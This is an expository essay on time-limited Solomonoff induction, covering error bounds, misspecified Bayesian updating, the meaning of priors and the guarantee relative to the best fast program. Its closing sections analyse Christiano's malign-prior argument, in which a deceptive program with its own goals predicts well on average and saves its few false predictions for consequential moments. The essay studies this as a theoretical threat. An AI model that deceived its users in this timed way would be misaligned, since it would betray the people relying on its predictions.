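Suppose eta is 0.01 bits and w is exactly 2^-K. For a source with K = 10, both terms are about 10. For K = 20, the first is 20 and the second is about 10,500. For K = 30, the second is about 10.7 million.

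A better proof could not remove the exponential term. Li and Teng show that for every positive eta, there are infinitely many computable sources on which some predictor satisfies the condition and still has an error of the order of K + eta · 2^K. This is possible because mu makes up only a share w of the data that the condition averages over, so an extra loss of eta/w on mu adds only eta to the average.

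The theorem shows that a good average cannot rule out this kind of failure, but it does not imply that trained networks fail this way. Li and Teng disclose that they used AI tools to develop and draft all the proofs, which they then checked and revised. The main idea of the lower bound is still easy to check by hand, because it uses the predictor from the previous section that guesses at random after an improbable opening.

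A further result covers cases between the average source and the worst one. If we test the predictor on sources drawn from a new prior that gives no source more than C times its weight in the mixture, the average extra error is at most of the order of log C + C · eta. For a family of sources that together hold a hundredth of the mixture's weight, C is 100, even if each member is extremely improbable. Changing the universal machine can make C much larger. If program lengths on the two machines differ by up to c bits, C can be as large as 4^c, or about a million for c = 10.

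A stricter kind of closeness would preserve the guarantee for every source. If the predictor gives each string at least half the probability that the ideal mixture gives it, its total log loss exceeds the mixture's by at most one bit on any data. But a test of average loss cannot establish this, because the property must hold even on strings that the test will almost never produce. Li and Teng suggest instead training on a higher power of the log loss, so that rare large losses count for more. Squaring the log loss shrinks the term eta/w to its square root, with eta now measured on the new objective, but adds a term to the bound that grows with the logarithm of the sequence's length.

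### Limits on agents and on predictors

The time-limited prior expresses a shortage of time as a restriction on hypotheses. Other theories place the restriction elsewhere.

Russell and Subramanian place the resource limit on the agent's own program. They define an agent function as a map from everything the agent has perceived so far to its next action. The function is feasible on a machine if some program for that machine produces each action at the right time. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program with the highest expected utility of all those the machine can run. Their example is tournament chess on a personal computer. A program that searched the game to its end would find the best move but lose on time. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them has the best expected score against a given population of opponents. This standard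 accounts for every step the agent takes, including any search through hypotheses, and does not require the agent to have hypotheses. It still requires a prior over the environments the agent might face.

Hutter's AIXItl limits the length and running time of candidate policies. It is a computable relative of AIXI, an ideal agent that chooses actions to maximise expected reward under a Solomonoff-style mixture of environments. Hutter's *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* says that replacing the full mixture with a time-limited one works for sequence prediction but fails for AIXI. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* explains that the modified agent would be guaranteed to outperform only brute-force planners, which are very poor at chess. AIXItl instead gives every policy of at most l bits t steps per cycle to propose an action and estimate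 its future reward. It admits a policy only if a proof of limited length shows that the policy never overestimates this reward, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. Hutter proves that this estimate is always at least as high as that of any admitted policy. After an initial search for proofs, which takes far longer, each cycle takes on the order of 2^l · t steps, or about a billion for l = 20 and t = 1,000. Because the theorem concerns provable estimates, it does not guarantee that AIXItl will match a policy that acts well but cannot justify its actions in time.

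*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) restricts the observer to a set of predictors V. It defines H_V(Y|X) as the lowest expected log loss that predictors in V can achieve on Y when they see X. The usable information that X carries about Y is H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X), the amount by which seeing X can lower that loss. If V contains every possible predictor, this is Shannon's mutual information. Suppose an encrypted message contains one of two equally likely orders. An observer who can break the code gains one bit from it. If no predictor in V can break the code, the usable information is close to zero, and decrypting the message raises it to one bit. Under Shannon's definition, processing a message can never add information about anything else. Usable information is defined using the best predictor in V for the true distribution, so it describes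 what a limited observer could achieve but not how the observer would find that predictor.

The idea is still in use. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) presents usable information as a generalisation of Shannon information that depends on the observer. It also defines usable information for single cases, where the value can be negative if the input misleads the predictor. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation can carry a lot of information about Y in a form so nonlinear that a limited predictor can use little of it.

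Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) reintroduce program length in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They consider programs that can both generate n-bit strings and compute their probabilities within T(n) steps, and select the one that minimises its own length plus its expected log loss on the data. The length of this program is the data's "epiplexity", the amount of structure an observer with this time limit can extract. Its expected log loss is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to such an observer.

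Finzi and colleagues' result on pseudorandom generators shows how much depends on where we put the limit. Such a generator quickly stretches a short secret seed into a long string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from coin flips. Cryptographers believe that these generators exist, but nobody has proved it. Suppose one stretches a 1,000-bit seed into a million bits. They prove that, for polynomial-time observers, the output's time-bounded entropy is nearly maximal, here almost a million bits, while its epiplexity is close to a small constant.

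A time-limited mixture does far better on the same string. The generator and seed together form a fast program, perhaps 1,500 bits long. If the length limit allows this program, the mixture's total log loss is at most about 1,500 bits. To achieve this, the mixture tries up to 2^1500 programs, which no polynomial-time observer can do. A time limit on the hypotheses therefore poorly describes a reasoner with little time, unless the reasoner can try them all.

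### Performance and belief

A description can match an agent's predictions exactly and still be wrong about the agent's beliefs. Someone who runs the cut-off procedure gives the 6-bit program no weight because it was too slow to check. If asked, she would hardly say that the program was certainly wrong, but the ideal reasoner whose predictions match hers gives it a probability of zero.

One reply is that the description is meant to predict performance. Russell and Subramanian similarly hold that what matters first about any agent is "what it does, not necessarily what it thinks". The bounds on log loss depend only on the probabilities an agent announces, which are the same whether it assigns a zero out of conviction or for lack of time.

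The reply works as long as the budget stays fixed. If we raise it from 1,000 steps to two billion, the procedure's probability for a 1 rises from 2/7 to 18/23 although no new data have come in. The ideal reasoner cannot make the same change, because Bayesian updating never raises a probability from zero. The description also wrongly implies that there is no reason to buy more computing time, since a reasoner who already updates perfectly has nothing to gain from it, but the person running the procedure may have good reason to buy more.

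## When the true program is outside the search space

Dropping a program because it is slow does not show that it is false. *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction* therefore concludes that the time limit "isn't really a Bayesian restriction", since we do not know that the true program is among those we can search.

The time limit removes programs because they take too long to run, which is not evidence that they are false. This differs from conditioning on evidence, which removes the hypotheses that the evidence rules out. So the prior that remains after the time limit is applied does not express what the reasoner knows about the source of the data.

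### The same arithmetic with a different justification

A Bayesian conditions on a proposition by discarding every hypothesis that conflicts with it and dividing the remaining weights by their sum. Discarding the programs that exceed the time limit and renormalizing gives the time-limited prior, so adopting that prior is the same calculation as conditioning on the proposition that the true program stays within the limit.

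Ana and Ben both use the four programs from the earlier table with a limit of 1,000 steps. The engineer who built the source told Ana that it never needs more than 1,000 steps, so she discards the 6-bit program, which needs a billion, and her probability for a 1 becomes 2/7. Ben knows nothing about the source, but his computer stops every program after 1,000 steps, so he also gets 2/7.

Ana's number uses everything she knows, but Ben's ignores the fact that his computer stopped a 6-bit program before it finished. If that program doesn't fit the data, the Solomonoff probability of a 1 is 2/7. If it fits, the probability is 18/23 when it prints a 1 next and 2/23 when it prints a 0. Ben's information is compatible with all three values, which range from about 0.09 to 0.78. By announcing 2/7, he assumes the program doesn't fit. That may be a fair guess, since most programs don't fit any given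 record, but he doesn't know whether it's true.

If a faster computer shows that the 6-bit program fits the data and prints a 1, Ben should move to 18/23. Ana should stay at 2/7, because she already had good reason to think this program was not the source.

### Whether slowness counts against a program

The third step of the argument, that a program's long running time is not evidence that it is false, is the most open to challenge. One reason to accept it is that the time limit usually depends on the reasoner's equipment. A computer ten times as fast lets more programs into the class without changing where the data came from.

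One objection is that the universe may itself be a fast computation. Whatever process produced today's data had done it by today, so a program that imitates the process step by step needs no more steps than it took. Discarding slower programs would then be a response to evidence.

This supports some time limit, but one far above the number of steps a predictor can run. A predictor is a small part of the universe, so it has only a small share of the universe's steps. Suppose the process behind a weather record takes 10^30 steps per bit, and a computer can spend 10^15 steps on each prediction. The evidence about speed lets us discard programs that need more than 10^30 steps, but the computer has to discard all those that need more than 10^15, which may include every program that matches the process. If it divides its steps equally among the roughly two million programs of at most 20 bits, each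 gets only about 500 million.

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* similarly points out that an agent cannot hold a model of a world bigger than itself. It also describes a logical obstacle. An agent whose model of the world included itself could choose to do the opposite of what the model predicted.

The objection holds for some small sources. If we know that a traffic light's controller runs at most 1,000 instructions between signals, we can discard programs that take far longer, with some allowance for translating the controller's instructions to our machine. This restriction is Bayesian because it uses something we have learned about the source. Losing a slow program may also do little harm. If we remove the slower of the two primality tests, the faster one still prints the same sequence. The true source drops out of the class only if every program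 that computes it is too slow or too long.

Someone might also sincerely believe that fast programs are more likely to be true. Past cases could support this belief. Someone who had traced a thousand similar sequences to their sources and found that 990 were fast would have some reason to expect the next source to be fast. But such a record is biased toward fast programs, because people can check those and often have to leave slow ones unresolved. A theory of how the source came to exist could also support the belief, for instance if some larger process divided computing time among programs, so that slow ones produced less output.

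Neither kind of support is likely to justify the limit a predictor actually uses. Such evidence would normally make slow programs gradually less probable as their running time increases, and it would have the same force for two people with different computers. A subjective Bayesian, who allows any coherent set of beliefs, could still adopt the time-limited prior without evidence. But probability zero is an extreme belief, since anyone who really held it would risk any sum against a slow program to win a penny.

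### Zero priors and the least bad hypothesis

Updating can never rescue a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero, but enough evidence can make up for a very small prior.

Suppose a predictor watches a fair coin but has only two hypotheses, that heads has probability 0.4 and that heads has probability 0.7. It starts with equal credence in each. Every head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.4 by 0.4/0.7, and every tail multiplies them by 0.6/0.3. On average, one toss changes the log odds by

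(1/2) · log2(0.4/0.7) + (1/2) · log2(0.6/0.3) ≈ 0.096 bits.

After 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the expected log odds favour a heads probability of 0.4 over 0.7 by about 96 bits, or about 10^29 to one. The 0.7 hypothesis leads only if at least 554 tosses land heads, which has about a one in 3,000 chance. The predictor becomes almost certain of a false hypothesis and keeps giving heads a probability of about 0.4.

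Suppose we add the true hypothesis, a fair coin, with a prior probability of 2^-100. Each toss raises its log odds against the 0.4 hypothesis by about 0.029 bits on average, so it becomes the most probable hypothesis after about 3,400 tosses. If its prior probability were zero, its posterior probability would stay zero after any number of tosses.

The predictor settles on 0.4 because its relative entropy from the fair coin is 0.029 bits per toss, compared with 0.126 for 0.7. The difference is the 0.096 bits just calculated. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved more generally that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a set of hypotheses he calls the asymptotic carrier. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, describes this set as the best approximations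 to the true source, in relative entropy, that the prior does not exclude. He adds that Berk's theorem requires independent observations from a single distribution and rather strong restrictions on the hypotheses.

If the carrier contains several hypotheses, the posterior need not settle on any of them. Suppose the coin is fair and the available biases are 0.4 and 0.6, which are equally far from the truth. Each toss moves the log odds between them up or down by about 0.58 bits, so the log odds follow a random walk. After 10,000 tosses, one hypothesis typically leads by about 58 bits, but the walk keeps returning to zero. The posterior puts almost all its weight on one false hypothesis, later puts almost all of it on the other, and never stops switching. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which the posterior does converge to a single hypothesis.

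Sequence prediction usually involves observations that depend on earlier ones, which Berk's 1966 theorem does not cover. Shalizi extends the result to such data. For each hypothesis nu, he defines a divergence rate,

h(nu) = limit, as n grows, of (1/n) · E[log2(mu(x)/nu(x))],

where x is the first n symbols and E is the average over data from the true source mu. This is the long-run extra log loss per symbol from predicting with nu. Shalizi's main assumption about the data is that the actual extra loss per symbol also settles at this rate. The posterior weight of nu then shrinks roughly as 2^(-n · (h(nu) − h_min)), where h_min is the lowest rate in the class.

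Infinite classes need further conditions. Shalizi requires that the prior not put too much weight on bad hypotheses whose faults take a long time to show. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended Berk's conclusion to models with infinitely many parameters, and the convergence rates they prove depend on the size of the class and how the prior spreads its weight. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which the prior puts positive weight close to the best hypothesis, as measured by relative entropy, but the posterior still fails to concentrate around it under another standard measure of distance.

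A class with limits on both running time and program length is finite, so these extra conditions are unnecessary. The posterior concentrates on the programs with the smallest extra loss per symbol, as long as each program's extra loss per symbol has a limit and that limit is finite for at least one program. The limit may not exist, though. Suppose the data alternate between blocks of 0s and blocks of 1s, each ten times as long as the one before. By the end of any block, most of the data so far consist of that block's symbol. A program that always gives 0 a 90% probability and one that always gives 1 a 90% probability therefore alternate for ever as the better predictor of the data so far.

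Predictions can still be good when the true source is outside the class. Shalizi's main example is a source that prints 1s in blocks of even length, separated by blocks of 0s of any length. His hypotheses are Markov chains, each of which predicts from a fixed number of preceding bits. None of them is the true source, because a run of 1s can fill any fixed memory, and the remembered bits then don't show whether the run's length so far is odd or even. But with a memory of 20 bits, this happens only when the last 20 bits are all 1s, which is at about one position in a thousand. For every chain, some chain with a longer memory predicts better, so the class has no best member. With a suitable prior, the posterior keeps moving towards chains with longer memories.

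The best available hypothesis can also predict worse than a blend of several. If the predictor with biases 0.4 and 0.7 gave them weights of 2/3 and 1/3, its probability for heads would be exactly 0.5. But updating drives the weight on the 0.4 hypothesis towards one. Bervoets, Faure and Renou contrast this behaviour with a non-Bayesian learning rule whose predictions converge to the best blend of the candidates.

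The predictor can't tell from its own beliefs that its prior excludes the truth. A theorem Joseph Doob proved in 1949 implies that, under mild conditions, a Bayesian is certain in advance that the posterior will converge to the truth. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2010) point out that a Bayesian whose prior excludes the truth is just as certain, and gives probability zero to the data on which convergence fails. For example, the predictor with biases 0.4 and 0.7 is certain that the long-run frequency of heads will be one of those two numbers, so it gives probability zero to a frequency of 0.5, which a fair coin is almost sure to produce.

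### What the probabilities mean

The probability of a hypothesis is normally interpreted as the probability that it is true. Vassend (2018), in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference*, points out that scientists cannot mean this when they give positive probabilities to hypotheses they know to be false. He calls this the interpretive problem. In one of his examples, meteorologists use a simple formula to estimate a tropical storm's maximum wind speed from its minimum air pressure. The formula depends on physically impossible idealisations, so they know that no choice of parameters makes it true. Under the normal interpretation, the probability axioms require them to give every version probability zero, which would end the inquiry before any data came in.

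Ben's problem is milder because, for all he knows, one of his programs is true. But he has no justification for making their probabilities sum to one. If he knew that all four programs in the table fit the data, and he accepted the Solomonoff weights, he would give the three fast ones a combined probability of 7/23, whereas the time-limited prior gives them a combined probability of one.

#### The best available predictor

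We could read a hypothesis's probability as the probability that it is the best predictor available, which it can be even if it is false. Vassend objects that the proposition "this hypothesis is the best" gives no definite probability to the data, so we cannot use it in Bayes' rule.

The coin illustrates his objection. The hypothesis that the bias is 0.4 gives heads a probability of 0.4. But "0.4 predicts better than 0.7" is true of every coin whose real bias is below about 0.553, including one that never lands heads. To calculate the probability of heads from this proposition, we need a probability for each possible bias, which requires more hypotheses than the two we started with.

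Suppose we do supply a larger set, and begin by treating all biases from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the probability that 0.4 is the better predictor is about 0.9996. Ordinary updating with only two hypotheses gives 0.4 a posterior probability that falls short of 1 by about one in 10^29. That is far too close to 1 to serve as the probability that 0.4 is the better predictor.

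Vassend proposes a related reading, in which the probability still belongs to the hypothesis itself but measures how likely that hypothesis is to be the closest to the truth among those considered. What counts as close depends on one's purpose. An engineer designing a building to withstand storms wants the formula that keeps the largest error in predicted wind speed smallest. If she considers only straight lines and knows that wind speed changes slowly with pressure, she can rule out some steep lines in advance. If she instead measured closeness by the smallest gap between the line and the true curve, steep lines would be more likely to be the closest, because they are more likely to cross the curve somewhere.

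This changes what the prior means, but it does not show that Bayes' rule is the right way to update it. Vassend acknowledges that the usual arguments for the rule depend on the standard interpretation and that another rule may sometimes be justified, as the overconfident coin predictor also suggests.

#### Belief under a supposition

Sprenger (2019), in *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference*, treats all the probabilities in a statistical model as hypothetical. The probability of a hypothesis is how strongly we would believe it if we supposed one of the model's hypotheses correctly described the source. He builds on the philosopher Frank Ramsey's idea that people judge how likely E is given H by adding H to what they know and reasoning from there. In this sense, a fair die has a probability of 1/36 of landing on six twice in a row even if nobody has ever made a perfectly fair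 die.

This interpretation suits the time limit well. Given that the source stays within 1,000 steps, the probability of a 1 is 2/7, whether or not anyone believes that it does. Ben's calculation correctly gives what follows from this supposition, and becomes a mistake only if he forgets that the result depends on it. On this interpretation, raising the limit can change his probability without new data because it changes what he is supposing.

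For the storm formula, meteorologists know that the supposition is false, so they have to reason about a world unlike their own. Vassend argues that we should look to the most similar world in which one of the formulas is true, and that any ranking of worlds by similarity corresponds to a ranking of hypotheses by closeness to the truth. If so, his interpretation and the counterfactual one are equivalent. Niiniluoto (2021), a philosopher who has worked on closeness to the truth, says this is basically right but the technical details need correction. Ben can avoid these difficulties by using an ordinary conditional probability, because he does not know that his supposition is false.

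Supposing that the source stays within the limit still doesn't tell Ben how to bet. Sprenger compares a statistical model to an engineer's calculation of a cannonball's path that ignores air resistance and needs correcting for it, but leaves open how to make such corrections in general. If Ben thinks there is an 80% chance that the source stays within the limit, his probability for a 1 is 0.8 · 2/7 plus 0.2 times the probability of a 1 if the source is slower. Without an estimate of that last probability, he can say only that his overall probability for a 1 lies between about 0.23 and 0.43.

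#### A reserve for everything else

Ben could assign the remaining 20% to a catch-all hypothesis that the source is something else. To update on data, he has to decide how probable the data are under the catch-all. The natural choice is to define it as a mixture of all the programs he excluded, with their Solomonoff weights, but this brings back the uncomputability that the time limit was meant to avoid.

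A simpler choice is to let the catch-all give every bit a probability of one half. It is then another specific hypothesis, which may also be false. Suppose the coin predictor reserves 1% of its prior weight for such a catch-all and divides the rest equally between 0.4 and 0.7. With a fair coin, the catch-all's weight passes that of 0.4 after about 190 tosses on average. If the coin's real bias is 0.52, the catch-all is false too, but it still ends up with nearly all the weight in the long run.

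Gelman and Shalizi warn that adding a catch-all hypothesis generally has substantial effects on the posterior, even if we can calculate how probable it makes the data. Sprenger objects instead that if scientists know their model is false, the catch-all should receive practically all the probability, which leaves nothing with which to compare the other hypotheses. This second objection is a serious problem for the storm formula, but not for Ben, who thinks his class may well contain the source.

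#### Priors as assumptions to test

Gelman and Shalizi treat the prior as one of the model's assumptions, chosen as a compromise between scientific knowledge, mathematical convenience and what is practical to compute. They reject the idea that it has to represent anyone's beliefs, since most statisticians do not believe their models are true and their priors can hardly state what they believe. On this view, limited computing time is a legitimate reason to restrict the prior, and the argument that a time limit does not express knowledge is much weaker.

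In return, the statistician has to test the model from outside. Gelman and Shalizi simulate new data from the fitted model and compare them with the real data. In the coin example, the fitted model puts nearly all its probability on a bias of 0.4, so only about one simulation in ten billion would produce 500 or more heads in 1,000 tosses. The test reveals that something is wrong even if nobody has thought of a fair coin.

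They used this method to study how income affects voting in the American states. Their initial model allowed some states to be more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect in all of them. Graphs comparing the model with survey data showed that it did not fit. When they let the effect of income vary, they found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that any of their models was true.

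*Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) includes a contributor's report that Gelman considers this philosophy underdeveloped. One difficulty is that a test detects only the kinds of fault it checks for. Suppose the source repeats 00101 forever and the model treats each bit as an independent toss with a 0.4 chance of a 1. The number of 1s matches the model's prediction, so a test that counts them finds nothing wrong. A test that counts adjacent pairs of 1s would expose the error, since the model predicts about 160 in 1,000 bits and the source never produces any.

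## The weaker guarantee that survives the time limit

A predictor whose class excludes the true source can still have a guarantee relative to the best program in its class. According to *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction*, the time limit weakens the frequentist guarantee. We can derive what remains of it with a short calculation.

### The bound relative to the best program

Let the class consist of probabilistic programs, each of which gives a probability for the next symbol within the time limit. A fair coin is then one short program. Let q be any program in the class and L(q) its length in bits. By dominance, the total log loss of the time-limited mixture, xi, is at most L(q) bits above q's on any string x, whatever produced it:

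−log2 xi(x) ≤ L(q) − log2 q(x).

To bring in the true source, we add log2 mu(x) to both sides:

log2(mu(x)/xi(x)) ≤ L(q) + log2(mu(x)/q(x)).

The left side is the mixture's excess log loss, the number of bits it loses on x beyond what someone who knew mu would lose. Averaging over strings of n symbols drawn from mu gives

expected excess log loss ≤ L(q) + D_n(mu‖q).

Here D_n(mu‖q) is the relative entropy from mu to q, which is the expected extra loss from predicting each symbol with q instead of mu, summed over all n symbols. The bound holds for every program q in the class, including the one that makes the right side smallest.

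The time limit affects the proof only by determining which programs can serve as q. The bound for M comes from the same argument with mu in place of q, which makes the relative entropy zero.

Bushnaq stated this result for time-limited and memory-limited programs in September 2025, and called q an "efficient predictor". In his version, the predictor receives an input at each step and predicts a one-bit label. He assumes nothing about where the inputs come from, so the bound still holds if they change from outdoor photographs to indoor ones.

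Bushnaq expects almost nothing in this part of his post to be new. Hutter had already given a two-line derivation for a source that has a "nearby" distribution in the class. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng et al., 2009) proves a version that takes the minimum over the class, for an agent whose observations depend on its actions.

### Three kinds of source

If the true source mu is in the class, we can choose q = mu and recover the old bound. For a 120-bit source that meets the time limit, the mixture's excess loss is at most 120 bits, however long the data run.

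Hutter's derivation extends this to some sources outside the class. If the relative entropy from mu to some q never exceeds c bits, the mixture predicts as well as if the source were in the class with a description c bits longer than q's. For example, suppose a source prints 300 bits that take a very long time to compute and then repeats a simple pattern forever. A fast program can treat the first 300 bits as coin flips and predict the rest exactly, so c is 300.

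Hutter also covers a source that picks one of several programs in the class at random and then runs it for ever. With two equally likely programs of 100 and 150 bits, the excess is at most 149 bits. This result doesn't cover the fair coin of the previous section, which matches a blend of the biases 0.4 and 0.7 only if the source picks between them again at every toss.

More often, the best available program is a good approximation that keeps making small errors. Suppose the true source is a 120-bit program that is too slow, and the class contains a 200-bit approximation that loses 0.001 bits per symbol, roughly the loss from giving a fair coin a 0.519 probability of heads. After n symbols the bound is 200 + 0.001n bits, which is 1,200 bits after a million symbols. Under M the bound would stay at 120 bits, up to the usual constant.

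An inequality that Veness and colleagues use converts this loss into errors in the probabilities. For binary data, an excess of 1,200 bits over a million symbols means that the root-mean-square difference between the time-limited mixture's probability for a 1 and the true probability is at most about 0.02. M's bound of 120 bits limits this difference to about 0.006. M's limit keeps falling as the data grow, but the time-limited mixture's limit never falls below about 0.019.

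Which program gives the best bound depends on how much data there is. Compare a 50-bit program that loses 0.01 bits per symbol with a 300-bit program that loses 0.001:

| Symbols seen | Bound from the 50-bit program | Bound from the 300-bit program |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 bits | 301 bits |
| 10,000 | 150 bits | 310 bits |
| 100,000 | 1,050 bits | 400 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 10,050 bits | 1,300 bits |

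The two bounds are equal when 50 + 0.01n = 300 + 0.001n, at about 27,800 symbols. The mixture satisfies both bounds at every n, so nobody has to know in advance which program is better or when to switch.

An approximation that learns can do much better than one with a fixed error. Suppose the source is a coin whose bias takes far too long to compute. A short, fast program can estimate the bias by Laplace's rule, which gives heads a probability of (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2). After n tosses, its total log loss exceeds that of the true bias by at most log2(n+1) bits, or about 20 bits for a million tosses. The bound still grows without limit, but the excess per toss shrinks to zero. Veness and colleagues describe the general case, in which the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities on average over time whenever D_n grows more slowly than n, although occasional large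 errors remain possible.

Bushnaq extends the bound to the functions a neural network can compute as its parameters vary, replacing L(q) with a measure of how much of the parameter space gives nearly the same predictions as some reference setting. If one setting in 2^300 matches the reference's log-probabilities to within 0.0001 bits on every possible input, the total prediction error after a million symbols is at most 300 + 100 bits, plus the relative entropy from the source to the reference setting.

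For some sources, no program in the class predicts better than a fair coin. If such a source prints a fixed sequence, the coin program, which gives each symbol probability one half, loses one bit per symbol. If that program is 20 bits long, the bound on the mixture's loss after a million symbols is 1,000,020 bits. Always answering one half already gives a loss of a million bits, so the bound guarantees only that the mixture does at most 20 bits worse than guessing.

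Such sources exist for every computable time-limited mixture, by the same construction used to show that M is uncomputable. A program computes the mixture's predictions and always prints the bit to which the mixture gives the lower probability. The mixture then loses at least n bits on the first n. Every program q in the class must therefore lose at least n − L(q) bits, so a 200-bit program can save at most 200 bits compared with coin flipping, however long the sequence. The program that prints the sequence can still be short, since it needs only the instructions for computing the mixture, and M would eventually predict the sequence almost perfectly.

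Veness and colleagues also conclude that if the mixture predicts badly, the class contains no good model. We can check part of this without knowing the source. If the mixture has lost 900,000 bits on a million symbols, every 200-bit program in the class has lost at least 899,800 bits. But we can't tell from these losses whether the source is really that random or follows a rule too slow to run.

### Why a good fast approximation might exist

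The bound is useful only if some fast program predicts the data well. *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction* gives a reason to expect one. A simple program can often predict a complicated one by tracking only some of its properties, which the essay calls coarse-graining. Its example is a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells that all change colour by a fixed rule. A simpler automaton predicts whether regions of the first will have the same or different densities of black and white, without tracking individual cells.

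One example is a ring with an even number of cells. At each step, a cell becomes black if it and its right-hand neighbour had different colours, and white otherwise. Suppose we divide the ring into pairs of neighbouring cells and label each pair "same" or "different" by colour. Two steps later, a pair is "different" exactly when it and the pair to its right had different labels. The labels therefore follow the same rule as the cells, but with half as many objects and half as many steps, so predicting them takes a quarter of the work.

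How much this helps depends on what the predictor has to predict. If the data are the labels, the coarse program is exact and the mixture has the full guarantee. If the data are the colours of all the cells, knowing the labels leaves the first cell of each pair a coin flip and settles the second. A program that knew only the labels would lose half a bit per cell, or 500,000 bits on a million cells. (This automaton is simple enough to run directly, so a predictor could do better here, but for a slow one the labels might be all it had.)

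Most coarse-grainings are inexact: the coarse rule holds for most detailed states but not all. The essay argues that an inexact one still beats chance, and the bound supports this. A 200-bit program that predicts with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time loses about 0.47 bits per symbol, so its bound becomes better than that of a 20-bit coin program after about 340 symbols. But a predictor can beat chance and still do much worse than the source. If the source prints a fixed sequence, the excess after a million symbols could still be about 469,000 bits.

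The argument also assumes its most important premise, that the true program has a fast coarse-graining. The essay suggests that simple patterns are more probable than complex ones, so what happened before is likely to happen again. This is a reason to expect short programs to do well, but a short program may be slow. For example, the sequence built to contradict the mixture has a short description, yet no program in the class can save more than its own length on it. A preference for simplicity therefore cannot establish that fast approximations exist. The essay's argument explains how an imperfect program can succeed in a world that has useful coarse-grainings, but we have to learn from experience whether ours does.

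Bushnaq argues directly from experience. He thinks that some problems probably have no efficient predictor, but observes that people predict many things quite well with a feasible amount of computation. "Why that is, I don't know," he writes, and suggests it may be because much of the world can be described in abstract terms. This position is more defensible, though the evidence is somewhat selective, because people tend to keep working on problems where prediction succeeds. Past success also doesn't bound the relative entropy on future data. A program that has lost 0.001 bits per symbol so far may do far worse once conditions change. The mixture would still be guaranteed to stay within L(q) bits of q, but both would predict badly.

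The same disagreement came up in the comments on Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). One participant objected that a time limit would usually exclude our universe, which is "insanely compute inefficient", so the surviving programs would not be scientific hypotheses in the usual sense. Another replied that most science outside particle physics consists of finding approximations that take less compute. The first answered that when we compare theories, we count only each theory's complexity, not that of the approximations we use to work out its consequences.

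The bound for M counts the length of a theory once. The bound for a time-limited mixture also counts the length of every approximation that its programs cannot derive from the theory in time. If a 120-bit theory needs a separate 200-bit approximation in each of 50 situations, the fast program that covers them all could be about 10,000 bits long. A bound that large may be acceptable when data are plentiful, but for a shorter record it could exceed the loss from guessing.

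### When the errors fall

Like M's bound, this one does not determine when the errors occur. Their timing matters most in the debate over malign priors, the subject of Wyeth's post. Paul Christiano argued that M may give substantial weight to programs that describe a simple universe whose inhabitants simulate other worlds. These inhabitants could make their simulations match our observations for a long time and then depart from them at an important moment to influence anyone who relies on M. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument but guesses that M is probably not malign in practice.

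One commenter defended time-limited Solomonoff induction by citing its error bound. Another replied that a program with its own goals could stay well within that bound by predicting very well on average, while choosing when to make its few false predictions.

The objection is correct. Suppose two programs fit all the data so far, a 200-bit program that will always be right and a 150-bit program that will sometimes be wrong. The shorter one starts with 2^50 times the weight. Each time it gives the actual bit a probability of only 1/4 while the longer one gives it a probability of 1, it loses two bits of its lead, so the two are level after 25 such errors. By then the mixture has lost about 50 bits, which is within its bound of 200. The bound is the same whether these errors come in the first hour or after a billion correct predictions. A false prediction about an action that nobody takes doesn't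 reduce the program's weight, because no observation contradicts it.

We can use current weights to bound future errors. After any amount of data, the mixture is still a mixture of the same programs, each with an updated weight. The derivation above therefore applies from that point on, and the mixture's future loss exceeds q's by at most minus log2 of q's current weight. In the example, the 200-bit program has a current weight of about 2^-50, so the future excess loss could be up to about 50 bits. If its weight were 1/2, the excess would be at most one bit. But someone who uses the mixture doesn't know which program will prove reliable.

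A misleading program may also need extra length to specify when to mislead. If it has to store the date, it can use only dates with short descriptions, and these become rare as the sequence grows. About two million descriptions are 20 bits or shorter, so they can pick out at most about two in every million of the first trillion symbols. Wyeth uses a similar argument to conclude that a predictor should eventually learn that it is not in a simulation of the sort that gets altered, but he warns that this could take many years. A program doesn't have to store a date if it instead waits for a recognisable event in the data.

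A time limit probably excludes the programs in Christiano's original argument, since simulating a universe until it produces a civilisation takes an enormous number of steps. The commenter is worried about programs fast enough to stay in the class, and the error bound cannot rule those out.

Even without misleading programs, a low average error can include rare large errors. In *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) bound the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the mixture's predictions, summed over all time along the sequence that actually occurs. They assume that the true source is in the class. For a source of weight 2^-120, the average total is at most 120 bits. Their theorem implies that the total stays below about 2,200 bits with 99% probability, whereas applying Markov's inequality to the average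 gives a bound of only 12,000 bits.

The paper also shows that large totals can occur. In its example, the source is a fair coin and the only other hypothesis is that every bit is a 1. If the two hypotheses have equal weight, the average total is at most one bit. But about one sequence in a million starts with twenty 1s. After those twenty 1s, the mixture assigns a probability of almost 1 to the next bit being a 1, and the total reaches about 96 bits.

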